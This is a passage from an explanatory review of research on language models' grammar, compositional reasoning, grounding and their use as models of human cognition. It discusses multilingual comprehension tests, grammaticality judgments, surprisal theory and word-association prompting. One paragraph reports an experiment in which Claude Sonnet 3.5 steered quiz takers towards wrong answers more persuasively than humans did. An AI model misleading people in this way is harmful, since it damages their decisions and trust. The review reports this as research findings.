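|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Chinese | 97% | 89% | 86% | 73% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

The models did well in most of the 12 languages, but nearly always worse than people. The only exceptions were GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian, where the difference was not significant.

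The size of the human lead in English depends partly on which people take the test. People scored 94% in this study, compared with about 90% in the 2024 experiment and 85% in the replication. Some of the difference may be statistical, because estimates of this kind can be higher than plain averages. Grok-3's 91% would be below the human score in this study but above the one in the replication.

The Japanese results are harder to explain away, because working out who kissed whom takes the same reasoning in any language, and all three models did it well in Spanish. Their near-chance scores in Japanese therefore suggest that they had trouble working out what the Japanese sentences meant. People had no such trouble; Japanese was among their best languages. Moskvina and colleagues found that the models were more accurate in languages closer to Spanish, and that the number of speakers mattered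 more for languages not written in the Latin alphabet. They suspect that the way models split text into word pieces suits some languages better than others.

The finding about stability did not hold up well. Grok-3 was more consistent than people in nine of the languages and DeepSeek-V3 in seven. In Japanese, one of those seven, DeepSeek-V3 got about half the answers wrong, so it often made the same mistake three times. Consistency also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Consistency is therefore poor evidence of whether a model understands sentences.

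All three models answer directly, whereas o1-mini and GPT-5 are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. The study does not show whether a reasoning model would also do badly in Japanese.

### The forecast about compositional reasoning

Murphy and colleagues tested a reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, in the 2025 paper that Futrell and Mahowald criticised for its question about "glarts". The model passed the simpler tests, such as identifying whom "they" refers to in a sentence about teachers and professors. It recognised all 11 ungrammatical sentences in a list of 16, but rejected three of the five that the researchers considered grammatical.

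Those three are not the best evidence. One was "John likes Mary's picture of himself", a type of sentence that syntax textbooks often cite as ungrammatical. Another, "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", makes sense only if Saul is a prize, such as a pet or a robot. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and that they had no human scores. Without those scores, the tests show how often the model agreed with the researchers but not whether people would have done better.

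When asked for a clearly ungrammatical sentence, the model wrote a grammatical one with a bizarre meaning. A person could have listed some random words. The model also accepted "The salmon was fast and delicious" as normal, although "fast" describes the live animal and "delicious" describes the food. These answers suggest that the model did not properly distinguish grammar from meaning, a distinction that string probabilities also blur.

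In a December 2025 paper, Murphy and colleagues concluded from such results that deep learning had hit a wall, and that human-like compositional reasoning was not readily attainable "simply through more compute". Ten months later, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many computing tasks. The proof has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson also reported that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, credited the proof with a completely new construction.

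Formal proofs depend strictly on composition. For the whole numbers, "Every number has a larger one" is true and "One number is larger than every other" is false, although the two statements contain nearly the same ideas. A long proof that confused such statements anywhere would fail the check. If the forecast means that systems of this kind cannot reason compositionally at a high level, the proof is strong evidence against it.

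Murphy and colleagues could reply by pointing to their qualifiers, "human-like" and "simply through more compute". The proof doesn't show that computing power alone was enough, because better training methods may have contributed too. Because a proof checker can catch bad attempts, a correct final proof is also little evidence of how many errors came before it. And every symbol in a formal proof has one fixed meaning, so Lean has no equivalent of the salmon, and a system could prove the conjecture and still miss what is odd about that sentence.

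### Words and the world

The remaining claim is about what philosophers call grounding. *Language writ large* describes it as people's capacity, based on perception and action, to connect words to the things they refer to, and says that ChatGPT lacks it completely. Leivada, Marcus and colleagues designed their number-for-letter task with this in mind, expecting people to use their experience of the world to fill the gaps in a damaged sentence.

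One test sentence was "3e resigned 3is job wi23o92 any warning". Replacing 3 with h, 2 with t and 9 with u gives "He resigned his job without any warning". People were almost perfect whether a sentence had two or three such substitutions, while the models did worse with three. Every model also produced some nonsense, and no person did anything similar. One answer to this sentence began "Eight eighteen resigned seventeen", as if the digits were numbers to spell out.

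The task therefore shows that those models gave fewer correct answers than people and made different mistakes. Its connection to grounding is much weaker, because a reader needs to know English spelling and which word would fit to recover "without", but needs no particular experience of the world. Models also receive text in word pieces, and a string like "wi23o92" breaks into unfamiliar ones, which could cause trouble for a system however much experience of the world it had.

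The results also come from older models, since the paper's account of them dates from September 2024 or earlier. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) informally tested several newer models on a message with every letter shifted 13 places along the alphabet. Even models that answered without extended reasoning could read it. The test used only one message in a common cipher, but it suggests that altered letters are not a lasting obstacle.

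The questions about kissing are even weaker evidence about grounding, because replacing "kissed" with an invented verb would leave every expected answer unchanged. It might even make the questions easier, since people's knowledge of kissing is what misleads them. If anything, a system with no connection to the world has an advantage on these questions. ICREA (2024), the Catalan research institution that employs Leivada, nevertheless summarised the experiment as showing that the anchoring of words in the real world cannot emerge from statistical inference.

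*Language in vivo vs. in silico*, a 2025 paper by Dentella, Günther and Leivada, makes a similar leap. Its title attributes the models' shortcomings to "impenetrable semantic reference", though one of the paper's main findings is that some models failed to spot ungrammatical sentences.

Models may well lack grounding, but the case for that rests on how they are trained and on what one thinks reference requires. Scores on these tests, which were low at first and have since been perfect, are little evidence either way. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* treats the lack of grounding and the lack of compositional structure as separate objections, and argues that language models could be plausible models of human understanding despite both.

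Günther and Leivada evidently think language models can be capable without human-like understanding. Both are senior authors on *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), by Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues. In that experiment, people took a quiz while either another person or Claude Sonnet 3.5 tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer in a live conversation. The human persuaders could earn bonuses for succeeding. Claude was more persuasive in both directions, and quiz takers did better when it steered them towards right answers and worse when it misled them.

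## Whether language models can serve as models of the human mind

Günther's research depends heavily on language models, yet papers he co-wrote reject them as theories of human language. These positions are compatible, because researchers use the models in at least three ways and each use makes a different claim about the mind:

| Use | What it claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
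| Theory of language | The model explains what speakers know and how they come to know it | Knowledge or learning that differs from people's |
| Process model | Some part of the model works like one mental process, such as relating word meanings | Human behaviour or brain responses that the model does not predict |
| Tool | The model supplies a useful number, such as how similar two words are | Inaccurate measurements |

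A tool can measure something reliably without being a theory of the system behind it. In their paper on sentences with digits in place of letters, Leivada and colleagues draw a similar distinction between models that represent a cognitive system in an informative way and "atheoretical mechanistic tools". Dentella, Günther and Leivada denied that the models they tested are theories, while in most of his own modelling Günther treats language models as tools or process models.

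### The case against language models as theories

In 2024, Leivada, Dentella and Günther answered critics of their grammar experiment by arguing that a model with human-like knowledge of grammar would do well on a grammar test, but a good score does not prove that it has such knowledge. Following Guest and Martin, they gave the example of a clock, which can show the right time without working, since even a stopped clock is right twice a day. They want evidence of how a model reaches its answers as well as how often it is right.

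This argument shows that a single test can't prove that a model has an ability, but enough varied tests can make a strong case for it. A stopped clock is right for one minute in every 720, so the chance that it is right at two randomly chosen times is about one in half a million. Even many tests would leave open how the model does the task, just as an accurate clock may run on a pendulum or on quartz.

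Leivada, Dentella and Günther say that a poor result on one task does not predict poor results on every other task, and they deny claiming that language models are bad at language in general.

They also object when researchers call a model human-like without testing people in the same way. *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, the 2025 paper by the same three researchers, describes a "human-like paradox" in which critics call the models human-like because their probabilities agree with human judgments, but reject the direct questions that work well for humans. Doing better than people isn't a sign of likeness either, so a model that could name 100 animals beginning with "m" in a minute would be impressive but not human-like.

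The paradox is less serious than it sounds, because different groups can need different tests of the same ability. Psychologists can't ask infants whether a sentence is grammatical, so they measure how long infants look or listen. They don't conclude from this that infants have non-human minds. But anyone who calls a model human-like needs human scores to compare it with, and should say in what respect the model resembles humans.

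The 2025 paper includes human scores. It asked whether larger models would close the gap found in 2023, using 40 of the original sentences. They covered four phenomena on which earlier models had done badly, such as comparatives ("Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did", which is ungrammatical). Google's Bard and ChatGPT-4 judged each sentence ten times. With the earlier answers from ChatGPT-3.5, this made 1,200 judgments. Bard and ChatGPT-3.5 did about equally well, and ChatGPT-4 did much better than both:

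| Measure | ChatGPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.3% | 76.1% |
| Answers that differed from the previous answer to the same sentence | 12.5% | 9.6% |
| Answers per sentence, out of ten, that contradicted the majority | 1.03 | 0.81 |

The last difference was not statistically significant. ChatGPT-4 was ahead of people only on the grammatical sentences, where it was right 93.5% of the time. Its accuracy on the ungrammatical ones works out to about 67%, which was lower than people's. It therefore answered yes to 33% of the ungrammatical sentences, a gap of about 60 points from its rate on the grammatical ones. The three models tested in 2023 had gaps of 11 to 18 points on the full set of sentences.

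Dentella, Günther and Leivada conclude that the remaining differences seem to be "of *kind*, not *scale*". Their results support this only weakly. They take ChatGPT-4's errors as a sign that it does not encode the relevant rules of grammar, although people made more errors. They attribute people's errors to lapses of memory or attention, and say that nobody has a theory of the models' limitations that would justify the same excuse. But the lack of such a theory is a reason to leave the question open. Inferring missing knowledge from one task is also close to the mistake they warned against a year earlier. Elsewhere they are more careful, and write that their results neither show that models cannot in principle learn language nor support any theory of innate grammar.

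The study can't isolate the effect of size either. The paper puts GPT-4 at 1.5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), but OpenAI did not publish its size, and the three models also differed in their training. The paper acknowledges that the sentences were online before Bard and ChatGPT-4 were given them.

### Three differences in how people and models learn

Dentella, Günther and Leivada trace the differences in performance to differences in learning, including the type of evidence available. Children hear what people say but are not given lists of ungrammatical sentences. The researchers argue that chatbots have the advantage of such negative evidence because people correct their output during training. But that kind of training mostly rewards useful answers, so it is doubtful that the corrections teach grammar. The researchers also quote ChatGPT-3.5's own account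 of its training, which is poor evidence because chatbots have no reliable access to such facts.

A stronger point is that models need enormous quantities of text, whereas people can create a language from very little input. Creole languages developed in communities that had no common language, and Al-Sayyid Bedouin Sign Language arose spontaneously. A theory of human language has to explain how people do this, and current language models do not. On this point, the 2025 paper agrees with Katzir's reply to Piantadosi.

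The remaining difference is reference to the world. A model trained only on text learns how words pattern together, and the paper suggests that the words may be "semantically impenetrable black boxes" to it. Günther's earlier work indicates that text contains more information about the visible world than this phrase implies. In 2022 he, Petilli, Vergallito and Marelli trained a system to convert word representations learned from text into representations learned from images. They applied it to new words, both concrete and abstract, and showed people each word with two pictures, one predicted by the system and one chosen at random. People tended to prefer the predicted picture even for the most abstract words, though less strongly than for concrete ones. The system needed images to learn the conversion, so text alone was not enough. But the conversion could work for new words only because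 the patterns in text partly match those in images.

### Competence without a human mechanism

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) argue that a model's grammatical competence can be genuine even if the model works nothing like a person. They compare this to addition. A model that has only memorised sums cannot really add, because it will fail on new ones, but a model that has learned a general method can, even if people use a different one. They call the refusal to accept this "mechanistic chauvinism", and they see it in the dispute over syntax. If linguists define syntactic competence as having the mental architecture they attribute to humans, language models lack it by definition, whatever they can do.

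The two philosophers also warn against concluding that a model lacks an ability when its failure has another cause. In one experiment on agreement across nested clauses, people did better than models, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better. The cause of a failure can also be inside the network. Some small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, had learned a general method while memorised answers still interfered with it.

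Millière and Rathkopf accept human cognition as a starting point for research, but not as a list of conditions that every competent system must meet. Their position responds to the possible objection that human cognition is the right standard because it is the only undisputed example of a mind that uses language.

Their argument defends the models' competence, but it doesn't show that language models are models of the mind. A network that adds correctly by a method no person uses is a bad theory of how people add. Dentella, Günther and Leivada could accept nearly all of the argument and still deny that language models are theories of human language.

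The vision scientist David Marr's standard framework describes a system at three levels: what it computes and why (computational), the procedure it uses (algorithmic) and the physical parts that carry it out (implementational). Resnik applies these levels in *Are language models models?*, a 2026 commentary on Futrell and Mahowald. He considers the claim that language models can serve as models of the human mind clearly false at the implementational level, "poorly motivated" at the algorithmic level and "problematic" at the computational level, and he recommends calling language models tools.

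Futrell and Mahowald reply with their comparison to vision, and add that details of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, are related to models of human working memory. They call language models "model systems", which is roughly what fruit flies are to biologists. The models show one way a system can learn and represent linguistic structure, and so suggest hypotheses about people, which can be worth testing even if they turn out to be wrong.

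Whether a model must also make human errors depends on its use. Generative linguists themselves separate competence from performance, so a theory of competence need not predict every error. A process model should predict them, because errors and delays are among the best evidence about how a mental process works. By that standard, GPT-5's perfect score on questions about who kissed whom makes it a poor model of how people read those texts. A weaker model that made errors on the same questions as people could be more informative.

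In vision, too, better performance does not necessarily make a better model of the mind. In 2024 Günther, Marelli and Petilli compared image-recognition networks with large sets of human data on how similar images look. Networks that classified images more accurately were no better at predicting the human data, and newer networks predicted it no better than those from 2014 and 2015. The researchers suspect that the newer networks had specialised in very fine distinctions between similar categories, which does little to capture overall similarity.

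### How Günther's research uses language models

In a 2025 overview, Günther and Cassani describe three ways psychologists of language use these models: calculating a word's surprisal, extracting embeddings (the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words), and prompting the model with questions as if it were a participant.

Surprisal looks like a simple measurement, but it often carries an assumption about the mind. Surprisal theory holds that a word is harder to process the less the reader expects it. The reader's expectations, $p_H$, are hidden, so researchers replace them with the probabilities of a language model, $q$:

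$$-\log p_H(w \mid \text{context}) \approx -\log q(w \mid \text{context})$$

*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) calls this the "cognitivist assumption". Without an assumption of this kind, researchers could keep trying models until one fitted their reading times, and no result could count against the theory. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) adds that choosing a model because it fits human data means choosing a particular algorithm. A tool can then become a process model without anyone having argued for it. Researchers should therefore find out what the model encodes before they treat it as a description of human language processing, even at Marr's computational level.

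In a 2026 study, Dudschig, Günther and Mackenzie used embeddings to predict the N400, an electrical brain response that is typically larger when a word does not fit its context, as in "I drink coffee with cream and dog". They reanalysed published brain recordings to compare two older systems that count which words occur together, LSA and HAL, with word2vec, a small network that learns by predicting words. HAL predicted the response better than LSA, and the prediction-based approach had an advantage over counting.

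They see this as consistent with the idea that such models could help explain how the brain handles language. The evidence is modest, and word2vec is far simpler than a large language model. Its embeddings may also succeed just because they measure similarity more accurately, which would reveal little about how the brain learns.

In 2024, De Varda, Gatti, Marelli and Günther tested whether people can give meaning to invented words such as "knackets" and "spechy". They took definitions that people had already written for real and invented words, and used 18 language models to represent the words and definitions as embeddings. They then checked whether each definition was closer to its own word than the definitions of other words were. It generally was, even for invented words. They got the same result when they repeated the test with new words and definitions, following a plan they had registered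 in advance.

Here the models are mainly tools for measuring how close two meanings are. The result is about people, whose definitions of "spechy" would not be systematically related to the word if its form suggested nothing. But the researchers also conclude that people use statistical regularities in language to help construct such meanings. This claim about a mental process is plausible because models that learn such regularities can match the words with the definitions. The models' success doesn't show that people use the same procedure.

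Sentence structure also provides clues to the meaning of unfamiliar words. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most or all of the content words in texts with nonsense words. Language models could often recover the meaning, for instance by translating "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair".

*Large language models are not about natural language* argues that the models shed no light on how children acquire language. This may be correct, but it is not an objection to this kind of research, because none of these studies requires a model to learn language as a child does.

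### What a model's answers reveal about its internal representations

The experiments that made Günther known in this dispute used prompting, which assumes that responses reflect internal representations. Psychologists make the same assumption about people. They cannot observe how a person represents the meaning of "dog", so they infer it from responses such as "cat", "leash" and "bark". With a language model, researchers can compare the responses directly with the internal representations.

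In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), including Günther, gave two word-association tasks to eight language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common English nouns. In the forced-choice task, a model saw one noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. Each noun had 313 of these trials, enough to pair it with every other noun. In the free-association task, the model produced five words in response to a noun, 126 times per noun. Across the eight models, the two tasks took more than 17.5 million trials.

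For each task, the researchers treated two nouns as similar if they drew similar responses. They then measured how well this similarity correlated with the similarity of the nouns inside the model, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. For comparison, they did the same with the internal representations of the other seven models and with two older sources of embeddings, FastText and BERT:

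| Source of the similarities | Correlation with the model's internal similarities |
|---|---|
| Internal representations of the other models | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

Based on the squared correlations, forced choice accounts for about 18% of the variation in internal similarity and free association for about 3%. Free association did slightly worse than FastText, which contains no information about the model in question. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap to the kind of data each task produces. In forced choice, all nouns share the same set of possible responses, which makes them easy to compare. Free association allows any word as a response, so two nouns often have few responses in common. Since this is a property of the task, it could affect experiments with people too.

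Most of what a model's behaviour revealed about its internal similarities was common to all the models. When the researchers predicted a model's internal similarities between held-out nouns, the other models and the older embeddings together explained 56.9% of the variation. Adding the model's own responses raised this only to 58.7%.

The results for prompting are mixed. A model's answers contain information about its internal representations, so the critics of the 2023 grammar experiment could not dismiss such answers altogether. But the correlation was more than twice as high in one task as in the other, even though both used the same models, the same nouns and about as many responses per noun. A poor result may therefore come from the task rather than the model. Schiekiera and colleagues conclude that behavioural tasks need careful engineering as measuring instruments, which is close to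 what those critics had asked for.

The study covered only how nouns are related. The advantage of forced choice may not extend to grammar, where a yes-no question already limits the possible answers. A similar check on grammaticality judgments would compare a model's answers with an internal signal like the one Li and Kim found. Researchers could then alter that signal and see whether the answers change, to test whether the model uses it.
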